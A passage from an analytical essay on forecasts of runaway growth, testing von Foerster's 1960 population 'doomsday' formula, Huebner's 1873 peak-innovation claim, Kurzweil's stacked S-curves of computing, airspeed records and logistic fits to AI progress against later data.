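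Both men support their reading with world population. LePoire (2023) writes that no real trend continues all the way to its singularity, and cites population to show this.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They argued that the logistic curve suits fruit flies in a milk bottle, where more flies mean more competition, but not human beings. Because people can communicate and cooperate, they reasoned, a larger population may be better at overcoming natural limits. They therefore assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with population.

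They fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. With N for the number of people and t for the year, they found

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The formula becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, and the paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way. It also calculates how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population data of their own times: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

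Korotayev says that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot meant that a pattern many centuries old was about to end, not that the population could become infinite. They joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". They proposed controlling population by cutting the average family to just over two children.

On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people. The table compares the 1960 formula with United Nations estimates, both at mid-year.

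| Year | 1960 formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked too cautious. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby checked it in *Science* in 1987, in a piece Umpleby lists as "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

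Yet Korotayev and LePoire date the break to the early 1970s, while *End of the world in 2026?* puts it around 2000. The date depends on whether one looks at the growth rate or the total population. The formula required growth of about 1.6 percent a year in the mid-1960s, 1.9 percent in the mid-1970s and 3.7 percent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and fell below the required rate around the mid-1970s. By then the population was 12 percent larger than the formula predicted, and the formula took another two decades to catch up, so comparing only the totals would have revealed the change some twenty years late.

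### What broke the feedback

The hyperbola depended on the loop in Kremer's model, in which more people improve technology and better technology supports more people. The second link broke as countries grew richer, when death rates fell and birth rates later followed, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two.

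Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which give people things they would rather do than have more children. He notes that only China, with a fifth of the world's people, imposed birth control nationwide by law. Education for women, better contraception and lower child mortality also contributed. Family size has almost reached the level the 1960 article recommended, mostly without the central control its authors had in mind.

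*End of the world in 2026?* faults the formula for omitting finite resources, the assumption behind the logistic curve. But population growth did not slow because food or space ran out. Birth rates fell while food production per person rose. A forecaster who used a logistic curve would have been right that growth would slow, but for the wrong reason, and any ceiling calculated from the food supply would have had little to do with the outcome.

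The failure was also easier to foresee from births by country than from two thousand years of world population totals, even though the totals fitted a simple formula so well. By 1960 birth rates had already fallen far in much of Europe and North America as incomes rose. This decline was not visible in the world totals because growth was accelerating elsewhere.

The case shows that a hyperbola can fit for centuries and still fail within a generation. But this feedback depended on how many children people choose to have, so other feedbacks may not break at a similar point. One with different links, such as AI that improves AI, would have to fail for different reasons.

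Korotayev connects the population curve to the pace of milestones in human history. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the gaps between them shrank by about the same factor. The pace of milestones would then be proportional to the number of people, as expected if each person has the same small chance of making a great discovery. This cannot explain the milestones in the billions of years before people existed, but it gives Korotayev a reason to expect the two curves to bend at the same time.

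The pace of milestones can fall below the hyperbola and still keep rising. World population has more than doubled since 1970. If the pace is proportional to population, milestones should now arrive more than twice as often as in 1970, and the pace should keep rising until population peaks, which the United Nations expects in the 2080s. If change has instead been slowing since the 1970s, as Korotayev believes, the average person must have been contributing less and less to it.

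## The claim that innovation per person peaked in 1873

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner dated the peak of innovation per person to 1873, a century before Korotayev's slowdown. He also estimated that technology had already come 85 percent of the way to its limit. Huebner, a physicist who worked on navigation technology for the US Navy, wrote the paper independently.

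### Huebner's count and his curve

Huebner took his data from *The History of Science and Technology*, a 2004 reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events. He kept the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, which he dated to 1453, and divided the number in each year by world population.

He expected this ratio to show whether technology has a limit. If there is no limit, each invention gives people more to build on, so the average person should become exponentially more innovative. If there is a limit, innovation per person should follow a bell curve, peaking halfway to the limit and then falling towards zero. He had an economic limit in mind, which he expected the world to reach before any physical one. For example, engineers could dig a canal across the continental United States, but it would never be worth the cost.

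For a constant population, Huebner used an ordinary Gaussian, the standard formula for a bell curve. He then assumed that a larger population makes the bell higher and narrower, as it would if more people used up the possibilities sooner. This gives

r = k₁ P^k₂ exp(−k₃ [P^k₂ (t − m)]²),

where r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. Fitting the formula to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003, he found k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and m = 1832. The bell is centered on 1832, but population growth moves the peak to 1873.

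The 1873 date is imprecise because the fitted rate varies by only about 1 percent between 1850 and 1900. In the data, the rate was highest in the 1840s.

After the peak the curve falls steeply. Huebner projected that technology would reach 90 percent of its limit in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038, and that innovation per person would drop in 2024 below the highest rate of the Dark Ages, three events per billion people. He warned that he did not mean to predict exact levels for particular years. As a second line of evidence, he divided the number of US patents granted to American residents by the country's population and found that this rate peaked in 1916.

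The limit comes from the formula, because any bell curve encloses a finite area and so guarantees a finite total. Here the total is about 8,500 events, which leaves around 1,300 after 2004. But a falling rate per person does not imply a limit. If the rate halved every time the population doubled, the world would keep producing the same number of innovations each year, and the total would grow without limit.

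### What happens to the total

Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, summarized Huebner's result as showing that innovation peaked in 1873 and had been declining since. This popular version of the claim leaves out the division by population. Huebner wrote that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. In his model, the number of innovations per year is population (P) times annual innovations per person (r), so the formula can show when the total peaked.

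In 1873 the world had about 1.3 billion people, so P^k₂ is 1.09 and the first part of the formula is 15.11 × 1.09 = 16.4. The exponential part is 0.97, because 1873 is only 41 years from the center of the bell. Multiplying the two parts gives a rate of about 16 events per billion people. In 2024, with about 8 billion people, the first part rises to 28.7, but the exponential part is only 0.10, so the rate is about 2.9. The table multiplies these rates by population.

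| Year | Population, billions | Events per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 23 |

In Huebner's model, total innovation kept rising after the supposed per-person peak in 1873 and had roughly doubled by about 1980. It then declined, but in 2024 it is still slightly higher than in 1873.

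The comparison with the Dark Ages changes in the same way. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler 2005), a *New Scientist* article, quoted Huebner as saying that the world would reach the "dark ages point" in 2024. But three events per billion people meant less than one event a year in the early Middle Ages, when the world had perhaps 300 million people, and nearly the same rate in 2024 means 23 a year. Huebner told Adler that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages, and that there would still be far more innovations a year than in medieval times.

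The total rate of innovation is usually a better measure of how fast the world is changing than the rate per person, because everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it. The rate per person is more relevant to how hard it is to invent something new. Huebner's curve puts the peak in the total rate around 1980, between Korotayev's date of the early 1970s and the date of about 1990 from Modis's original fit. A peak around 1980 is still a saturation claim, but it falls in the recent past, where these curves are least reliable.

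Huebner also compared his curve with an exponential fitted to the cumulative level of technology between 1453 and 1873. This exponential grows by 0.7 percent a year and so doubles only once a century, while Kurzweil says the rate of progress doubles every decade. In 2004, 131 years after the peak, the exponential is at 90 percent of Huebner's limit and his own curve is at 85 percent, so the cumulative totals differ by only about 6 percent. The yearly numbers differ more, with 53 events on the exponential and 34 on the bell curve, so the case for a slowdown depends on how completely Bunch and Hellemans covered the last few decades.

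Doubling the population in the formula from 8 billion to 16 billion also lowers the number of events it gives for 2024, from 23 to 17. This would make sense only if the extra people had been alive for centuries and had already used up many of the possible inventions. The formula includes the current population and the date but not the number of inventions already made, so it does not really describe a stock of ideas running out.

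### The choice of denominator

Huebner argued that dividing by population, if anything, understated the decline in the twentieth century. World income per person grew 9.6-fold between 1900 and 2000, while population grew 3.8-fold. Dividing innovations by income per person would therefore make the decline about two and a half times as large. He thought dividing by education spending per person would probably also show a steeper decline.

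Income per person is a strange divisor, however, because it rises largely as a result of innovation. Dividing by it means that the benefits of past inventions lower the measured rate of present innovation. The tenfold rise in income also fits poorly with Huebner's interpretation that technology was approaching an economic limit during the twentieth century.

Dividing by world population creates a different problem, which Huebner acknowledged. Many people live in poor countries whose populations have grown quickly but which have contributed little to new technology. In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) therefore argued that people who produce innovations are a declining share of the world's population. If so, innovation per person can fall even if every innovator is as productive as before.

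The most detailed evidence on where inventions come from is in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026). The paper used language models to identify 54,079 technological innovations up to 1999 from English Wikipedia, and to record when and where each first worked. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people produced half of all innovations. The world average of innovations per person therefore depends heavily on population growth in places that produced few of them.

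Their results by country are hard to reconcile with a worldwide limit on what can be invented, which should have slowed the leading country, the United States, as well. American innovations per person rose steadily for more than two centuries. Britain's stagnated from the Second Industrial Revolution, in the late nineteenth century, and Germany's and France's declined after the Second World War.

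Buera and colleagues also find no peak in 1873 for the world as a whole. Innovations per person, counted over the preceding fifty years, kept rising after that date and levelled off only in the second half of the twentieth century, as population came to grow as fast as the number of innovations. World population more than doubled in that half-century, so the total number of innovations still grew quickly.

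### What gets into a history book

Huebner's result depends on one book, and Kurzweil told Adler that its list of events was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. Huebner argues in the paper that subjective criteria are acceptable if the compilers apply them consistently over time. That condition is reasonable but difficult to meet across five and a half centuries.

The list has some obvious inconsistencies. It includes 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, about 4 percent of the total that Huebner's formula gives for those years. Huebner cites them as evidence that he has understated the decline, since most were small improvements on the first flight. They also show that the number of entries tracks innovation only loosely. Deleting minor entries from recent decades would steepen the decline, as he says, but the comparison would be informative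 only if minor entries from the 1840s were deleted too.

A compiler's bias could distort the count of innovations in either direction. In a set of journal-club slides titled *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence*, Kaplinski (2013) notes that Huebner's source may overestimate recent innovations. Modis suspected the same bias in his milestones, and here it would hide a real decline. But a book has limited space, and if its editors give each recent decade about the same number of pages, entries per person will fall whenever population grows.

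Nobel prizes are an extreme case of limited space, because there are only three science prizes a year, however much science people do. *An empirical study of the per capita yield of science Nobel prizes* (2018) calculates that the American yield per person has fallen by a factor of 2.4 since 1972. But prizes per person must fall worldwide as population grows, and they also fall in a single country when other countries get better at science.

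John Smart, who runs the Acceleration Studies Foundation and expects a singularity between 2040 and 2080, accepted Huebner's findings but told Adler that innovation seems to be slowing because more of it happens inside machines, where people don't notice it. Designing a modern car takes an enormous amount of computation, none of which looks like an invention. Bailey makes a similar point that a Ford Model T and a Toyota Prius would both count as automobiles, although the technology under their hoods is very different.

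Huebner replied that it doesn't matter whether people or machines produce an innovation, and that an innovation is probably minor if chroniclers of technology don't notice it. This is reasonable for single innovations but not for long series of small ones. Most of the improvements behind the growth in computing power per dollar were probably too small to be listed in a history of technology, yet their combined effect was large. By Huebner's count, the level of technology in 2004 was less than two and a half times that of 1873, which is implausibly low as a measure of what people could do.

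Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation. He said some of these had followed exponential trends and others had not. This avoids the compiler's judgement, although someone still has to choose which capabilities matter. Drexler also told Adler that nanotechnology would break through Huebner's limit by making desktop atom-by-atom manufacturing possible. He allowed many years for this, and it has not happened yet.

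### Do other lists agree?

Defenders of the declining trend reply that other reference works show it too. *By their words ye shall know them* argues that the method is robust because such works agree to a striking degree on what counts as a major innovation. The most systematic comparison is Woodley's *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence* (2012). The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Huebner's index correlated at 0.865 with numbers from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* and at 0.853 with an index based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. Huebner's index also correlated with one Woodley made by dividing Bunch and Hellemans's events by the population of developed countries only.

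These correlations are good evidence that innovation per person rose over several centuries, but much weaker evidence that it then fell. Murray's data end in 1950, when Huebner's fitted rate had dropped only from 15.9 to 13.1, so the comparison covers mostly the rise. It covers fifty decades, but neighboring decades resemble each other, so they are not fifty independent observations. Woodley's index for developed countries is a useful check on the denominator, but not on the compilers' choices, because it uses the same book.

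The Adam Smith Institute reads the index based on Asimov as showing a roughly fivefold fall in innovation per person over the past hundred years. Population grew almost fourfold in that time, so total innovation would have fallen by a fifth or more. On Huebner's curve, total innovation rose by about 40 percent between 1900 and 2000. Two indices with a correlation of 0.85 can therefore show opposite trends in total innovation.

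Woodley tried to explain the pattern with "genotypic IQ", the part of intelligence that he attributes to genes. He argued that it had risen in Western populations until about 1850 and then fallen because less intelligent people had more children. His estimates correlated with innovation rates at about 0.87. But as Kaplinski notes, no IQ data exist for people who lived between the fifteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth. Woodley took the rise from a computer model and extrapolated the fall from later estimates. A series built to rise until 1850 and then decline will correlate with any other series of that shape, so the correlation is very weak evidence for a genetic cause.

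The Wikipedia data are the main evidence against a nineteenth-century peak, but they also have weaknesses. Buera and colleagues have over six times as many entries as Bunch and Hellemans, and a minor device from 1980 is probably more likely to have its own article than one from 1850. They tried to limit such problems by stopping at 1999 and by excluding individual models, so that the iPhone would count but not the iPhone 13. They also found that countries with more innovations per person in their data tend to have more patents per person. But this check compares countries over the last decades of the twentieth century, so it cannot show whether Wikipedia covers different centuries equally well. The date of the peak, and perhaps its existence, seems to depend on who made the list.

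### American patents since 2005

Patent counts don't depend on subjective lists, because the patent office records exactly how many patents it grants. Huebner's data stopped in the 1990s, so later counts can test his conclusion. He noticed an upswing in that decade but still judged that the series looked more like a bell curve than an exponential.

Smart disputed this almost at once. In a review quoted in stbalbach's MetaFilter thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he reported that patents per person were already back to 95 percent of their 1914 peak. He used a different patent office table from Huebner's, so part of the gap between their figures may have come from what each table counted. Based on the official count of American utility patents (patents for inventions) in FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents*, the rate was about 300 per million people in 2003 and fell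 to 253 in 2005. The peak in Huebner's chart is a little under 400, so his interpretation was still defensible in 2005.

The patent rate soon rose. Dividing the same official counts by population gives 386 patents per million people in 2012, about 440 in 2015 and 509 in 2019. By 2019 the rate had doubled in fourteen years and was more than a quarter higher than in 1916, so it cannot have followed a bell curve that peaked in 1916.

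The rate has fallen since then. StatNano's *Total patents in USPTO (Patent)*, which uses a broader count, shows 17 percent fewer American patents in 2025 than in 2019. If utility patents fell by the same proportion, the current rate is about 400 per million, close to the old peak. The full series therefore has two peaks a century apart and supports neither Huebner's bell curve nor steady exponential growth.

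More patents need not mean more innovation. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) points out that changes in patent law and in the patent office's resources often change patent counts, and that patents differ greatly in importance. These problems weaken the evidence for the earlier decline as much as the evidence for the recent rise.

Kelly and colleagues looked for important patents by comparing the texts of those granted since 1840. They counted a patent as a breakthrough if it differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. Breakthroughs came in three waves, during the mid to late nineteenth century, the 1920s and 1930s, and the period after 1980. The first wave fits Huebner's golden age, but a single bell curve would not produce the other two.

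Another analysis of patent texts supports Huebner better. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Innovation Puzzle* (2024), the economist Aakash Kalyani classes a patent as creative if it uses original terminology, as patents on "cloud computing" did in 2007. American inventors received 50 percent more patents per person in the 2000s than in the 1950s, but only about half as many creative ones. Productivity growth, the rate at which the economy gets more output from the same labor and capital, also fell by about half. These findings fit Huebner's suspicion that a growing share of innovations improve existing technology.

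New terminology is an imperfect sign of originality, though, and Kalyani warns that both patents and productivity statistics may miss innovation in services. Online retailing, for instance, made shopping more convenient in ways economists find hard to measure. The patent record rules out the simple decline that Huebner saw in it, but the average invention may still have become less fundamental.

### Limits of technology and limits of people

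Huebner compared technology to a tree. He told Adler that people had already discovered most of the major branches, such as transportation and energy generation, and were now filling in the twigs and leaves. He also explained his curve by suggesting that innovation might be reaching the limits of the human brain. People now receive far more information than they can process, and sending them more will not make them more inventive.

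The two explanations fit the same data but have different implications. If few useful inventions remain, faster or more numerous inventors will only exhaust them sooner. If many remain but people find them harder to make, a better inventor could speed progress up again. Huebner's formula can't distinguish these cases because it contains only the population and the date.

Smart suggested a third explanation, that innovation by people might level off as incomes rise because those who already have good housing and transport care less about new technology and more about personal growth. This would be a limit on demand, like the one that slowed population growth, and would not indicate how much remains to invent.

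Independent evidence suggests that invention has become harder for people. *The Innovation Paradox* (2023) cites studies that found inventors are older when they make their first invention and receive fewer patents each. Economists have built this growing difficulty into their growth models. But overall innovation can rise even as each inventor produces less. *The fall of the innovation empire and its possible rise*, a review of research productivity, cites a study that found patent applications per technical worker fell between 1870 and 1940. For most of that period, American patents per person were rising towards their peak because more people were doing technical work.

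Huebner named several inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again: technologies that filter and prioritize information, ways to improve the brain's capacity, artificial intelligence, and a genetically engineered, highly intelligent organism. *The Innovation Paradox* also suggests creative AI as a remedy for declining originality. Huebner's forecast therefore has an exception for AI, which most singularity forecasters now expect to drive rapid change. His reply to Smart widens the exception, since he was willing to count innovations by machines as long as chroniclers noticed them. If machines do much of the inventing, population is no longer the right denominator, and a decline in innovation per person since 1873 would be a poor guide to how fast technology will change.

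## Whether successive S-curves add up to an exponential

Huebner's exception for AI and other new aids to invention is an example of a more general reply to the saturation objection. One method may reach its limit, but the total can keep growing if another method replaces it in time. Kurzweil made this reply in 2001, and much of his case depends on it. He accepts that each method, which he calls a "paradigm", follows an S-curve.

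His main example is a series of five computing paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, then machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his count, a new paradigm had succeeded an old one four times. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth, after the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip. Optical, DNA and quantum computing were other candidates. He has also argued that a paradigm near its end creates pressure for research into the next one, which would explain why successors arrive when people need them.

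### When a stack of S-curves is exponential

Mathematically, the reply can work. Suppose the curves are logistic and all have the same starting growth rate, a. Each ceiling is R times the last, and the curves start T years apart. If L(t) is one of these curves, the total is

S(t) = … + R⁻¹L(t + T) + L(t) + RL(t − T) + R²L(t − 2T) + …

Now move T years ahead. The term L(t) becomes L(t + T), which is R times the term before it in the sum. The same is true of every other term, so

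S(t + T) = R × S(t).

If a new S-curve starts every T years, with a ceiling R times as high as the last one's, the total grows R-fold every T years for ever, although every curve in it levels off. With R = 32 and T = 10, the total doubles five times in ten years, or once every two years. Curves that start six years apart, with each ceiling eight times as high as the last, would give the same rate.

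The sum is finite only if a is greater than (ln R)/T, so each curve must at first grow faster than the total. In the example, a new paradigm has to start with a doubling time of less than two years. It needs the faster growth because it begins far behind the old one and has to catch up.

The table compares an endless series with one that stops. The ceilings are 1, 32, 1,024 and so on, the inflection points come every 10 years starting in year 0, and a is 0.5 per year.

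| Year | Endless series | Series that stops at the 1,024 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 26 | 24 |
| 20 | 825 | 545 |
| 30 | 26,400 | 1,050 |
| 40 | 845,000 | 1,057 |

In year 10 the two totals differ by only 7 percent, although one series has only one curve whose main growth is still ahead. That last curve supplies 97 percent of the series' final total, so the total levels off when the curve does. A long run of new curves taking over from old ones therefore looks much the same whether or not another curve will follow.

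Modis grants that S-curves can follow one another but says that slow periods separate them, while things "regroup and reorganize themselves". Whether these slow periods occur depends on how much the curves overlap. In the table's endless series, the total stays within about 6 percent of a true exponential. If each curve is twice as steep, with a = 1, the overlap shrinks, and the total grows 2.3-fold in one five-year stretch and 14-fold in the next. It still grows 32-fold every decade, because slow periods lower the long-run rate only if they delay the next curve.

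The reply therefore works only if new paradigms arrive on time and keep getting larger. If each new one adds only as much as the last, the total rises in a straight line. If the intervals shrink by a fixed proportion while R stays the same, infinitely many paradigms have to arrive before a finite date, as with Modis's exponential fit to the milestones. The formula gives no reason to expect any of these patterns. Physical limits must eventually end any series of computing paradigms, but new ones could stop arriving long before that.

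### A century of computing

Computing offers the best evidence that successor technologies do arrive. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern computers, and found that performance had improved between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold since people calculated by hand. That is more than forty doublings across several quite different technologies.

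The growth was far from steady. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus estimated a gain of perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, then 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. Among Kurzweil's 49 machines, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910, which implies roughly a thousandfold gain by 1940. Some of this gap may arise because Nordhaus included the cost of the operator's labor, which limits how much a faster adding machine can save.

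The dates of the paradigms don't fit a regular series either. In Nordhaus's data, electromechanical machines begin in 1902, relays in 1939, vacuum tubes in 1942, transistors in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971. The gaps are 37, 3, 14 and 15 years, and in the 55 years since 1971 nothing has replaced the integrated circuit. Most of the growth in computing power has therefore come within Kurzweil's fifth paradigm. One can preserve the pattern by dividing that paradigm into smaller ones, such as single processors, multiple processors and graphics chips, but the number of successors then depends on how finely one divides it.

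The fifth paradigm has had a partial failure. Until about 2004, designers could double the number of transistors in a given area of chip without increasing its power use, a relationship called Dennard scaling. When this stopped working, heat kept clock speeds from rising much further. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) tracks the cost of computation. For central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in most computers, it matches benchmark scores to chip prices. For graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once, it uses performance figures from the research group Epoch AI. The table converts the paper's logarithmic rates into percentages.

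| Period | Yearly fall in CPU cost | Years for CPU performance per dollar to double | Yearly fall in GPU cost | Years for GPU performance per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | 1.5 | | |
| 2005–2015 (GPUs from 2006) | 19% | 3.4 | 28% | 2.1 |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 | 17% | 3.7 |

The CPU figure for the last period is an average of four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost rose. Without that benchmark the yearly fall would be about 9 percent, which is still a sharp slowdown. GPU costs fell faster, but their decline slowed too. Coyle and Hampton's combined figures for the two kinds of chip show the cost falling by 4 to 17 percent a year after 2015, depending on how much computing they assume had moved to GPUs. They conclude that progress slowed only from the mid-2010s, but their combined figures show the rate of decline dropping by nearly half after 2005.

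Chips designed for AI have since brought growth back close to its old pace. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Growth was also about 49 percent a year over the longer period from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300, which is about 37 times as cost-effective.

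This is much faster than the GPU trend that Coyle and Hampton found, probably in part because Epoch AI measures the low-precision arithmetic in which AI chips specialize. A successor did arrive, but it helps a narrower range of programs. It speeds up those that can do thousands of calculations at the same time, and does little for those whose steps must run in order.

Kurzweil's stronger claim, that the growth rate rises, has fared worse. In 2001 he forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, which he equated with one human brain. At the end of 2025, an inflation-adjusted $1,000 bought roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second on AI chips, about a sixtieth of the forecast. At 49 percent growth a year, closing the gap would take another ten years.

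Older data did show acceleration. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six series covering storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each with and without cost. Five of them reach back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record performances and fitted the formula

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

which turns into an exponential as λ approaches zero and reaches infinity at a finite date if λ is negative and growth is upward. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so doubling times had been shrinking and a single exponential was too slow a description of recent growth.

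This is good evidence against early saturation, but it doesn't establish that acceleration continues. Nagy and colleagues also tried two exponentials joined at a break. This model beat the accelerating formula in five of the six series on a score that penalizes extra parameters, but the differences were too small to choose between the two. If the two-part model is right, growth sped up once and then held steady, much as Nordhaus found. Nagy and colleagues doubted that the trends were sustainable, and their data, which other researchers published in 2006, came too early to show much of the slowdown in CPUs.

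### Air speed, where no successor came

Aviation once looked as promising as computing. Kevin Kelly's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, published on The Technium, describes how in 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speed of the fastest air vehicles and extended the curve. The extended curve reached orbital speed within four years, although no machine could then fly that fast. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Kelly thinks such curves may reveal something built into technology, and cites Kurzweil's five paradigms of computing as further evidence.

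For aircraft, the same trend soon ended. The first recognized speed record, in 1906, was 25.6 miles (41 km) per hour, according to Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds*. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record then rose by an average of 16 miles per hour each year until just before a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it in 1956, and by 129 miles per hour each year from then until 1965. Jets had replaced propellers, as Kurzweil's pattern requires. On 28 July 1976 an American SR-71 Blackbird reached 3,530 km per hour, a record that still stood four decades later, according to *40 Years Ago Today* (2016), a press release from the FAI, the federation that keeps aviation records.

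Between 1906 and 1976, the airspeed record doubled about every eleven years. Had that pace continued, an aircraft would now fly at some 86,000 km per hour, more than twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. The technology to fly faster than the Blackbird existed. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber in flight, passed 7,000 km per hour in 1967. But few customers would pay for faster aircraft that could take off by themselves, and satellites took over much of the Blackbird's reconnaissance work. Airline flights didn't get faster either. FEE's *Innovation for commercial flight has died off* notes that crossing the Atlantic takes as long as it did forty years earlier.

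Whether a successor technology appeared therefore depends on what one measures. Rockets continued the trend for vehicles in general, but not for airplanes. Kurzweil measures calculations per dollar, which is broad enough to include almost any new kind of machine, so a successor is easier to find.

Modis expects computing power to level off, as air speed did, at least 25 orders of magnitude below the highest levels Kurzweil has forecast. He thinks this will happen mostly because people will stop wanting more, as they stopped wanting faster cars. Recent demand does not support this. Spending on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks rose from less than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending also affects how quickly technology improves. Kelly reports that IBM raised the density of its hard disks by about 25 percent a year until smaller competitors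 began to catch up, then set a target of 60 percent, and by the late 1990s the rate was over 100 percent. But spending on AI chips cannot keep growing sixteenfold every three years, so part of the present pace of improvement may depend on spending that follows its own S-curve.

### Modis's envelope

Modis also answers Kurzweil with an argument he first published in 1994 and repeated in his 2012 chapter. He argues that a series of S-curves traces a larger S-curve, the envelope, which also levels off. Each S-curve in the series is bigger and lasts longer than the one before until the envelope reaches its midpoint, and after that they become smaller and shorter. In terms of the derivation above, R starts above 1 and later falls below it.

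His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the growth of Italy's railways, in three waves. In both, something outside the curve limits the total, since there are only so many stable elements and Italy has room for only so many railways. Computing power per dollar has no such limit near its present level, so the examples don't show that its envelope is about to flatten.

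Modis uses the length of the steps, which he calls life cycles, to estimate how far along the envelope a technology is. His figures for the second half of the envelope are as follows.

| Length of life cycle compared with the longest | Share of the envelope's ceiling reached |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 41% | 80% |
| 30% | 87% |
| 24% | 91% |
| 17% | 97% |

He imagines a laborer at a computer factory who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The laborer could conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil would draw the opposite conclusion, because he considers shorter intervals between paradigms a sign of acceleration. Both inferences need an assumption about how much each product improves on the last, which the laborer can't learn from the names. More frequent products mean faster progress if the improvements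 are as large as before, but progress may be running out if the improvements are shrinking too.

Modis used Microsoft Windows as his own test case. Windows XP had lasted longest before its replacement, Vista lasted 57 percent as long, and Windows 7 would last 53 percent as long if Windows 8 came out in 2012. He concluded that Windows technology would then be between 69 and 80 percent exhausted, and that its growth would end by the late 2020s.

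Microsoft's later release dates broke the pattern. Windows 8 did appear in 2012, and Windows 10 followed in 2015, but Windows 11 didn't replace Windows 10 until October 2021. Windows 10 had then lasted more than six years, about a fifth longer than XP. Modis's method treats the longest life cycle as the midpoint, so the midpoint moved from XP to Windows 10, and Windows went back to 50 percent of its ceiling. The method is also very sensitive to what counts as a new system. Counting Windows 8.1, which came out less than a year after Windows 8, would have put Windows at about 96 percent of its ceiling in 2013, even though the same method would have put it at 50 percent in 2021.

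The long life of Windows 10 had more to do with Microsoft's commercial decision to issue regular updates in place of new versions than with any technical limit. Modis writes in the same chapter that life cycles lengthen as an industry matures. If both longer and shorter life cycles can indicate maturity, their length is a poor measure of a technology's maturity.

An envelope may also be followed by another. Modis suggests that after a lull of about twenty years, a new series of S-curves may begin around 2030 for both chips and operating systems. The earlier envelope would then be one step in a larger curve. To say that growth will stop at a certain level, he would need to know the ceiling of the largest curve, which is no easier to estimate from early data than the ceiling of a single S-curve.

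### Three waves of AI

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to apply stacked logistic curves to AI. Their main data are cumulative counts of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They fitted the sum of three logistic curves, whereas some other models of AI progress multiply S-curves.

| Wave | Inflection point | Systems added by the end of the wave |
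|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

On this fit, AI was developing fastest around 2024. The third wave, based on deep learning, would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation appears, and the total in 2040 would be about twice that of 2023. A separate logistic fit to counts of AI papers also has its inflection point around 2024. Jin and colleagues conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

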